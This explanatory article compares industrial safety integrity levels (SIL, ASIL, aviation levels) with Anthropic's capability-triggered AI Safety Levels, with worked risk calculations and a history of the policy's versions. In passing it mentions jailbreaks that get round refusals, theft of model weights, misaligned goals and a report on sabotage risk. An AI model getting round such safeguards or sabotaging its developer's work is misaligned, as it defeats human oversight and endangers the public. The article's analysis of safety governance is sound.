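# Safety integrity levels and capability-tiered AI safety levels: which suits general-purpose models?

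## What is a safety level, and what is it for?

A safety level is a grade, usually a number or a letter, that ties a danger to the precautions people take against it. Engineers assign such grades to the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant and to the brakes of a car. Biology laboratories have numbered safety levels, and since 2023 some AI developers have used their own levels for AI models. All these grades have much the same purpose, which is to make people work harder at safety where more could go wrong. But they apply to different kinds of things, and the similar labels make this easy to miss. A "level 3" can describe a source of danger, a set of locks and procedures, or the dependability of a single switch.

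### Harm, hazard and risk

The usual vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. *Safety aspects* defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, such as a broken wrist, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wet floor, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

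IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from a professional body for workplace safety, uses a wet floor to show the difference between hazard and risk. Blocking off the wet patch makes a slip less likely but leaves the hazard in place, while mopping it up removes both the hazard and the risk.

ISO/IEC break the probability of harm down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose 500 people a day cross the wet patch, one in a hundred slips, and nine out of ten who slip catch a handrail. That makes 500 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.5 falls a day, or one every two days. If a barrier then reduces only the exposure, to ten people a day, there is one fall every hundred days, although the floor is just as slippery.

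No one can eliminate every hazard. A kitchen knife sharp enough to cut a carrot can also cut a finger, and households accept the occasional cut. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, in line with the current values of their society. Calling something "safe" is therefore partly a judgement about what people will accept. ISO/IEC advise against using "safety" as a label, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word as a promise that nothing can happen to them. A tolerable risk may also need to be reassessed when new technology makes it affordable to reduce that risk further.

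When a risk is too high, ISO/IEC set a fixed order for the remedies. Designers should first try to change the product to remove or reduce the hazard, then add guards and protective devices, and lastly give users information. Design comes first because even good guards fail or people get round them, and not everyone reads the instructions.

A safety function is a protection that has to act, such as switching off an electric kettle when it boils dry. In a basic guide to its standard for such functions, IEC (2004) illustrates the definition with the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power performs a safety function because it must respond correctly to an input. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't a safety function because it only has to be there.

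A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many kinds of task and was not built for one defined function. The same chatbot may plan a week's meals, correct a spreadsheet and explain a medicine leaflet. The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adopts a definition of frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

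Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, apply the ISO/IEC vocabulary to such models and find that most of it fits. What AI researchers call a threat model, an account of how a system could cause damage, seems to them equivalent to a hazardous event. The term "harm" is harder to apply. The first safety policy of the AI developer Anthropic covered only catastrophes, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left lesser harms to the company's other work. Feakins and colleagues are uneasy about such cut-offs. They ask whether a model's pursuit of a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once the damage runs into billions, and who decides. A broken wrist would count as harm under the ISO/IEC definition but fall far below the AI threshold, so people from the two fields can mean quite different things by "high risk".

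The two fields also differ on misuse. ISO/IEC expect designers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses the supplier didn't intend but that are easy to predict from how people behave, such as standing on a swivel chair to change a light bulb. But IEC states that its standard for safety functions does not cover precautions against unauthorised people damaging or interfering with those functions. For general-purpose models, a user who sets out to cause harm is one of the main worries.

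### Why industries sort systems into levels

IEC explains the reasoning with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock must cut the motor and apply the brake. Hazard analysis determines what the interlock has to do, which in this example is to stop the blade within one second once the cover has risen 5 mm. A separate assessment determines how dependable the interlock must be, based on how badly a failure could injure the operator, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and how often the operator opens the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. An interlock with the same job can therefore need more careful engineering on one machine than on another. The one in IEC's example gets safety integrity level (SIL) 2, on a scale where SIL 4 is the strictest.

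The principle of proportionality is that effort, evidence and scrutiny should grow with what is at stake. It also applies at the bottom of a scale. If a system's safety functions need less dependability than SIL 1, IEC's standard does not apply to it, and Anthropic's first policy required no safeguards for an AI system that can only play chess. Money and expert attention are limited, so a firm that uses them on trivial hazards has less left for serious ones.

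A firm could follow the principle without levels by weighing each risk separately. Levels mostly add a common language. An operator ordering a shutdown system can name a level, and a supplier who has never visited the plant knows which requirements to meet. IEC lists better communication of requirements and more efficient supply chains among the aims of its standard. An inspector can also check a claim against a published list instead of arguing the case from the beginning.

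Safety levels are a coarse measure of risk. Risk varies smoothly, so two nearly identical systems on either side of a boundary can face very different demands. It may also be unclear where the boundaries belong. Anthropic at first promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A capability threshold is a stated ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

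### Three things a level can grade

A safety level can describe how dangerous a source is, how strict its safeguards are, or how much confidence there is that the safeguards work. For a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus, the first kind of level would depend on how ill the virus makes people and how easily it spreads. The second would depend on the laboratory's airlocks, air filters and locked freezers. The third would depend on the evidence from inspections. An outside team that measures the airflow gives much more reason to believe that the filters work than a checklist the staff fill in themselves.

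A hazard, the precautions against it, and the evidence that those precautions work can each merit a different grade. A lethal virus may be kept in a laboratory with weak precautions, so a high grade would be an accurate warning about the virus but false reassurance about the laboratory. A laboratory may also have every required filter but no inspection for ten years, so nobody knows whether the filters leak. Biosafety levels, the best-known scheme in this setting, grade the laboratory's precautions. A virus handled at "level 4" is usually dangerous, but the label describes the building and the way people work in it.

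Confidence needs a separate grade because nobody can determine it by examining the equipment alone. IEC notes that electronic and programmable systems are usually too complex for engineers, in practice, to determine every way they might fail or test everything they might do. Two interlocks with identical parts can therefore deserve different degrees of trust, depending largely on how carefully people wrote the specification and checked the design.

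### Two families of levels

The older family began with the standard IEC 61508. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) dates the first parts of that standard to 1998. Carmakers have had a related standard, ISO 26262, since 2011. Both standards start from a known function and grade how dependable it must be, using SIL 1 to 4 in industry and automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D in cars.

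Capability-tiered AI safety levels, the newer kind, date from 19 September 2023, when the first Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took effect. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels. These schemes start from a model's capabilities and require stronger safeguards once it can do something sufficiently dangerous.

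A safety integrity level (SIL) is mainly a grade of confidence that a safety function will work, or in the IEC's words, "what degree of certainty is necessary". It applies to the safety function, such as an interlock that stops a blade, rather than to the blade itself. The danger posed by the blade is a reason to require SIL 2 or SIL 3 for the interlock. The standard then prescribes techniques for reaching the required level, with more rigorous techniques for higher levels.

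An ASL is mainly a level of safeguards, though early usage was looser. Anthropic (2023) explained in a footnote that a label such as "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safety measures, but that for convenience it also called a model "ASL-3" if the model's capabilities required those measures. "An ASL-3 model" therefore needed the safeguards but did not necessarily have them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, follows the stricter usage and treats the levels as the required mitigations. Anthropic stopped applying the labels to models in October 2024, and since February 2026 it has used them only for safeguards it already maintains on existing models.

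Feakins and colleagues suggest that AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are a potential analogue of SILs, but they note that SILs are usually backed by industry standards, while ASLs rest on voluntary commitments by developers. The two seem similar in purpose but less similar in what they grade. SIL 3 is a claim about how likely one function is to work, whereas ASL-3 is a label for a package of safeguards around a whole model, and how likely that package is to withstand a determined attacker has to be established separately. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the same number on both scales as equivalent.

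The families agree that safety effort should be proportional. Anthropic (2026), on the web page for its policy, calls for risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and few safety engineers would object to proportionality. The families disagree about what the effort should be proportional to. IEC says that nobody can determine whether something is safe without considering the whole system and the environment with which it interacts. That is workable for an interlock on one machine, but a general-purpose model has no single environment. People use it in hospitals, schools and software firms, and they find uses its developer never anticipated. Grading the model by its abilities avoids having to list all those uses, but it also leaves out much of what made the wet floor risky or harmless, above all how many people walk across it.

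What should determine how strict the safeguards on a general-purpose model are? It could be the damage a failure would do in a particular use, along with the number of people at risk and their chance of escaping harm. It could also be the model's abilities, regardless of how people use it, or some combination of the two.

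## How is a safety integrity level worked out for a known function?

A safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the gap between the risk a machine or plant would pose without a particular safety function and the risk people will tolerate. The function has to close that gap, so a wider gap requires a higher level.

IEC 61508 sets out the order of the work, but IEC notes in its 2025 draft of a new edition that the standard neither sets a SIL for any particular function nor dictates how to determine one. The edition in force dates from 2010. The vote on its replacement closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association, an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page.

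### From a hazard to a number

For a chemical plant vessel that holds gas under pressure, for example, engineers first identify the hazard and the event they fear. Here, the pressure could rise too far and burst the vessel, and the blast could kill someone nearby. They then describe a function that would prevent this, such as closing the feed valve when the pressure passes a set limit.

Next they estimate how often the vessel would burst without the new function. They may count the plant's existing protections, provided these would work independently of the new function. IEC 61508 limits how reliable they may assume the plant's ordinary control system to be. Unless that system itself meets the standard, they may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in eleven years. Without this limit, they could be tempted to assume that the control system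 almost never fails, which would make the remaining risk look small and the new function cheap.

The engineers compare their estimate with a tolerable frequency for the same event. IEC 61508 gives no figure for this, so the company or its regulator must choose one. The standard's guidance includes an example method, which sorts events into six categories of likelihood and four of consequence, from minor injuries to several deaths, and puts each combination into one of four risk classes. Class I risks are unacceptable in any circumstances, and class IV risks are acceptable as they stand. A class II risk is tolerable only if reducing it further is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. A class III risk is tolerable if reducing it further would cost more than the improvement is worth.

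The last step is a division:

*highest permitted probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without the function*

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safety function fails when needed. Its reciprocal is the risk reduction factor, which is how many times rarer the function must make the event. Severity affects the required probability only through the tolerable frequency, which is far higher for an event that bruises someone than for one that kills.

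The engineers then look up the result in a table.

| Level | Functions used on demand: probability of failure per demand | Risk reduction factor (on demand) | Functions in continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
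| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. The scale stops at SIL 4 because the IEC does not allow a failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single electronic system.

The on-demand figures apply to functions needed once a year or less, and the hourly figures to functions needed more often or all the time. The choice depends on how often the function is needed, not how often the equipment runs. An airbag's electronics run whenever the car does, but most airbags never have to inflate, so the on-demand figures apply.

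The two kinds of function need different measures because their failures do harm at different moments. A broken emergency shutdown does no harm until the pressure rises, so engineers measure the chance that it is already broken when that happens. For a car's electronic steering, they measure how often it breaks, because a failure at speed is immediately dangerous.

Suppose a shutdown device develops hidden faults at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and technicians test it once a year. A fault then goes undiscovered for half a year on average, or 4,380 hours, so the chance that the device is broken when the pressure rises is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 4,380 = 0.0022, which is in the SIL 2 band. If technicians tested the same device every month, the chance would fall to about 0.00018, in the SIL 3 band. The level claimed for a safety function therefore depends partly on how people will maintain it.

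A rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, amounts to one failure in about 1,140 years. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on railways by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), equates SIL 4 with one failure every 100,000 years. That is roughly right for the strict end of the SIL 4 band, but the lenient end allows one every 11,400 years.

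### A pressure vessel, worked through

Suppose the pressure in the vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The vessel already has a relief valve, which fails to open one time in a hundred. Without further protection, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once every thousand years.

The company has decided it can tolerate 5 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year, equivalent to one burst a year among 200,000 such vessels. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the expected frequency gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻³, so the new shutdown function may fail at most 5 times in 1,000 demands. Its risk reduction factor is 200, which puts it in SIL 2.

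The result is sensitive to things that have nothing to do with the shutdown function itself, as a few changes to the example show.

| Assumptions | Bursts a year without the new function | Permitted failures per demand | Risk reduction factor | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 200 | SIL 2 |
| Relief valve fails one time in ten | 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 | SIL 3 |
| No relief valve | 10⁻¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 | SIL 4 |
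| Company tolerates ten times as many bursts | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻² | 20 | SIL 1 |

The shutdown does the same job in every row, and the burst is equally severe. Only the other protection and the company's risk tolerance differ, and these differences are enough to change the required safety integrity level from one end of the scale to the other.

The calculation is also valid only if the relief valve and the shutdown fail independently. If both sense pressure through the same narrow pipe, a blockage could disable them together, and multiplying their separate failure rates would make the vessel look much safer than it is.

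The specification should state the target of 5 failures in 1,000 demands as well as the level. A shutdown that fails 9 times in 1,000 demands is still within the SIL 2 band, but it would allow 9 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year, nearly twice what the company tolerates.

Counting protections one after another like this is called layer of protection analysis, and it is the usual method in large process plants. Engineers who lack good figures can instead use a risk graph or a matrix, which combines rough categories. Part 5 of the standard describes several methods, but IEC cautions that its examples are simplified and are not a definitive account of any method.

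Sometimes the gap is too small to need any level. If the company tolerated one burst in 2,000 years, the shutdown would only have to work half the time, far below what SIL 1 requires. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, covers such cases in the process industries. Below SIL 1, the only parts of the industry's version of the standard that apply are those used to work out the level, but operators still have a legal duty to keep the equipment in efficient working order.

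Once engineers know the required level, they have to design a system that meets it. The system needs a low enough calculated failure rate and a minimum amount of redundancy, and the engineers must show that they specified, designed and tested every device with the care that the level requires. For software at the higher levels, this can mean testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

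These demands on method exist because of systematic failures, which result from faults in specification or design and recur whenever the same conditions recur. IEC accepts that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets engineers treat the numerical target as achieved once they have met all the requirements for the level. Some safety engineers dispute this inference.

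### How carmakers derive an ASIL

ISO 26262 replaces the division with a look-up table. Carmakers rate how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. The table converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), so carmakers don't have to put a figure on tolerable risk for each function.

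A study by NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety, shows the whole process for steer-by-wire, in which electronics replace the steering column in carrying the driver's commands to the wheels. The analysts listed 24 functions of a generic system and asked how each could deviate from its purpose. For example, the sensor that measures the driver's effort at the steering wheel might stop working, or report too much force, too little, or force in the opposite direction. They identified 138 malfunctions, 84 of which could lead to a hazard. After combining these results with those from a second method and existing industry guidance, they arrived at six hazards, such as the car swerving when nobody has turned the wheel.

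They then rated the hazards on the scales in ISO 26262.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
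| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Each scale also has a class 0 for cases that are harmless, practically impossible or generally controllable, and these cases need no ASIL. To make severity less subjective, one method in the standard uses a medical scale that grades injuries from 0 to 6. A crash counts as S3 if it carries more than a 10% chance of an injury graded 5 or 6.

The ratings combine as follows. QM stands for quality management, meaning that the carmaker's ordinary quality controls are enough.

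| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Half of the 36 combinations need no ASIL, and only one leads to ASIL D. The level depends on the sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step therefore has the same effect on any of the three scales, so a function whose failure could cause a deadly crash can get a lower level if the situation is rare.

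*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives typical ratings of ASIL D for an airbag that inflates without a crash, ASIL B for brake light failure, and ASIL A for loss of the rear lights on both sides.

### One steering fault at two levels of exposure

In one situation from the NHTSA study, a car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a country road when the steering turns the wheels without a command, and the car collides head-on with oncoming traffic. The crash could kill, so severity is S3. The analysts thought driving at such speeds on such roads could easily make up more than 10% of driving time, so exposure is E4. Hardly any driver could correct the swerve in time, so controllability is C3. In the table, the combination of S3, E4 and C3 corresponds to ASIL D.

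Suppose the same fault could cause the crash only in a situation that drivers seldom meet. Exposure would then fall to E2. Severity would stay at S3 and controllability at C3, because the collision would be just as deadly and the driver just as helpless, but the result would drop two levels, to ASIL B.

A carmaker couldn't earn this reduction just by pointing to a rare situation, because ISO 26262 requires analysts to use the most severe result for each hazard. The NHTSA analysts considered 14 driving situations, which differed in speed, road type and whether pedestrians were present. The level would fall only if every situation that leads to a higher level became rarer or less dangerous. Designers can sometimes arrange this by restricting where a system operates. Lohn suggests limiting self-driving cars to dry, sunny regions.

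Exposure here means the share of its time a car spends in the situation, not how likely the steering is to fail. It does not grow with sales, so a million cars that each spend a tenth of their time on country roads get the same E4 rating as a hundred such cars.

Controllability can change without any change to the part that fails. Becker, Brewer and colleagues point out in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems* that people find it hard to stay attentive when they only monitor a car that steers itself. They therefore analyse drivers who are ready to take over separately from drivers who are not. Lohn expects some systems to move to higher ASILs as automation spreads, because human drivers will provide less help.

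All three ratings involve judgement, so two teams may disagree about whether an ordinary driver could control a swerving car. To make ratings more consistent, SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a method and worked results for systems that control a car's motion. It covers only collision hazards.

Engineers consider severity and exposure when they work out a SIL, as they did for the interlock on IEC's guarded blade, although the finished SIL states only a probability of failure. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* therefore describes the finished SIL better than the process when it calls SILs one-dimensional and ASILs three-dimensional. The larger difference is that ISO 26262 fixes the trade-off between the factors in advance for the whole car industry, while IEC 61508 leaves it to the plant.

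### The level belongs to a function

A SIL describes one safety function, not the equipment that carries it out or any part of that equipment, according to the IEC explanation reproduced in Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* On the Copenhagen Metro, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report, the functions that prevent conflicting train movements and control speed are SIL 4, while door control is SIL 3. The steer-by-wire system in the NHTSA study has safety goals at three levels: ASIL D for preventing the car from steering itself, B for giving the driver the right feel at the wheel, and A for preventing drag from the rear wheels. Calling the whole product "an ASIL D steering system" would hide the fact that some of its functions need a much lower level.

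Suppliers advertise sensors and valves as "SIL 2". According to Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, this label states the highest level that engineers can claim for a function that uses the part. It doesn't mean that the function will reach that level. Omron gives the example of a suitable part installed incorrectly. A function can also fall short when every part is installed correctly. If a shutdown needs a sensor, a controller and a valve, and each fails 4 times in 1,000 demands, every part is within the SIL 2 band. But the shutdown fails if any one of them does, which happens about 12 times in 1,000 demands, so the function only reaches SIL 1.

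### Splitting a requirement between independent elements

Redundancy has the opposite effect, because engineers can meet a strict requirement with less dependable parts if the parts do not fail together. In Lohn's two examples from the car industry, designers may split an ASIL D requirement between two ASIL B elements, or an ASIL C requirement between one ASIL A and one ASIL B element. For the pressure vessel, if either of two separate shutdown channels can stop the feed, each may fail on 7 in 100 demands, because both fail together only 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 of the time, just within the target of 0.005. But if both channels share a power supply that is down on 1 demand in 100, the chance of failure rises to about 0.015, three times the target, and the pair drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

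Designers therefore have to demonstrate independence rather than assume it. The NHTSA study describes a steering system with three controllers that ignores any one whose output differs from the other two, and it calls for an analysis of causes that could disable several at once. Another design keeps a mechanical steering column, which a clutch engages when the electronics detect a fault. The column offers protection that a second computer may not, because two computers running the same program share every mistake in it. Duplication of that kind helps against a worn circuit but not against a systematic failure.

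If a single controller handles a SIL 1 alarm and a SIL 3 shutdown without sufficient separation, IEC requires the whole controller to meet SIL 3 requirements. Otherwise, a fault in the alarm function could disable the shutdown.

### Aviation's levels

Aircraft software has design assurance levels from A to E, with A the strictest, the reverse of the order used for cars. The levels correspond to the effect a failure could have, which is catastrophic at A, hazardous at B, major at C, minor at D and none at E. Lohn lists autopilots and electronic flight controls among the systems at levels A and B, and telemetry among those at C and D. Air traffic management software has a separate scale, from AL1 to AL6.

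Lohn lines up the schemes by approximate failures per hour:

| Failures per hour (approximate) | Industry (IEC 61508) | Cars (ISO 26262) | Aircraft | Air traffic management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | – | – | A | AL1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | ASIL D | – | – |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | ASIL B and C | B | AL2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | ASIL A | – | – |
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | – | C | AL3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | – | – | – | AL4 |
| 10⁻³ | – | – | D | AL5 |
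| More than 10⁻³ | – | – | E | AL6 |

The aviation scales cover a wider range than the others, reaching down to systems whose failure hardly matters. The rows match levels only roughly. For instance, ASIL D is listed next to SIL 4, but its figure of 10⁻⁸ is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, so it could almost as well be listed next to SIL 3.

Lohn admits that treating the levels as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice, and the problem is greatest for software. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, warns that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware failures. Developers of level A software show that they have carried out the prescribed design, review and testing, rather than calculating that the program will fail once in a billion hours.

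## How do capability-triggered AI safety levels work, and how have they changed?

Under capability-triggered safety levels, a developer names a dangerous ability in advance and promises that if one of its models has that ability, it will put stricter safeguards in place before continuing training or release. Anthropic calls these promises if-then commitments. Its procedure is easiest to follow in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025. The example used here is the ability to help people with basic technical training obtain chemical or biological weapons.

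### From a dangerous ability to a set of safeguards

In version 2.2, Anthropic named this threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. To judge whether the help is significant, Anthropic compares it with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, with funding and up to a year to work but no specialist expertise. Because the baseline stays at 2023, Anthropic can't judge a new model harmless just because last year's models were almost as helpful. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and its list of the specific skills that would count is confidential.

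Testing has two stages. Staff first check whether a model is notably more capable than the last one they fully assessed. If it is, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated, they begin a comprehensive assessment, ideally finishing within about a month. They identify who might misuse the model and how, then test whether it has the skills each kind of misuse requires. They test versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because an attacker might get around refusals with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They also forecast how much scores could rise before the next assessment.

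To keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, Anthropic has to make a convincing case that the model is far enough below the threshold. If it can't, for example because its tests are inconclusive, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold by adopting the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model doesn't need ASL-4.

Each threshold in version 2.2 had its own required safeguards:

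| Threshold | Ability | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons | ASL-3 for deployment and for security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4 for both, still undefined |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 for security, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
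| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 for security, and probably a written case |

The deployment standard concerns misuse by users. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of defence: access controls suited to the type of user, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, monitoring that examines conversations afterwards, and a procedure to find and patch new jailbreaks. The security standard concerns theft of the weights. ASL-2 security only has to stop most opportunistic thieves, while ASL-3 security has to withstand criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targets Anthropic. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy 5–10% of its employees.

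Testers then try to get round the defences as an attacker would. Anthropic set no required number of hours or pass mark for this testing, so it gives no figure comparable to the permitted probability of failure for a shutdown valve.

If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those fell short, it would have to withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also have to pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Training could resume before the deployment standard was met, presumably because outsiders can't misuse a model before they have access to it.

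### ASL-3 without a confirmed crossing

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer show that the model was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold, which was enough to trigger the safeguards under its policy, even though it had not shown that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic later described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had begun to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could not argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a novice could produce a weapon with a model's help, so the company could not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

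The ambiguity did little harm to the safeguards, because Anthropic added protection when in doubt and found the cost reasonable. It did more harm to the policy's influence on other companies and governments. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them to act too, but a developer has a weak case if it can say only that it cannot rule out a danger.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before the activation, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the danger behind CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak that works on every topic is more likely to cause than theft. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic still eased the standard in the same month it first had to meet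 it.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

### How developers measure capability

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because the testers may not have drawn it out. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. It also found that one round of tests was three days late and that nobody had properly established the safety margin meant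 to ensure that a model passing today's tests would still be safe after a sixfold scale-up. Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation could not yet support such precise predictions.

Thorough tests are slow, so developers also want an easy-to-get number they can use to decide when to run one. The obvious candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it from the size of a data centre. However, it doesn't measure how well the developer uses those operations.

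Anthropic therefore adopted a measure it calls Effective Compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. If a model performs as well as the old training method would with four times the operations, it has four times the Effective Compute, however many operations its training took. A fourfold rise triggered a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic described the measure as an open research question. It added the six-month limit because Effective Compute could not capture later improvements in fine-tuning and prompting.

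Anthropic roughly estimated that between 2018 and 2024, the compute used for frontier models grew 4.2-fold each year, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year, and techniques applied after the main training added a further factor of 3 each year. Multiplied together, these give effective growth of about 35-fold a year. Over two years, a count of operations alone would show about 18-fold growth, while effective growth would be about 1,200-fold.

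Newer evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until they could sufficiently understand and monitor their models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

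The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, illustrate the objection. They compare loss, where lower is better, with an index of overall capability, where higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but differ by 15.5 points in capability, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is not the most capable. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. According to oaoage, Kaplan also warned that developers could change the loss figure through their training setup or test format, and that a limit on loss would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

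Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that this count includes reinforcement learning. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, so a rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would have missed them. backslashN saw this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Compute seems useful for deciding when to test a model, which is how Anthropic used its adjusted measure of compute, but it is a poor basis for deciding which safeguards the model needs.

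### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic has changed its policy eight times since 2023.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Levels classify models as well as naming their safeguards |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Levels name safeguards only, with separate capability thresholds |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
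| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; implied commitment to pause dropped |
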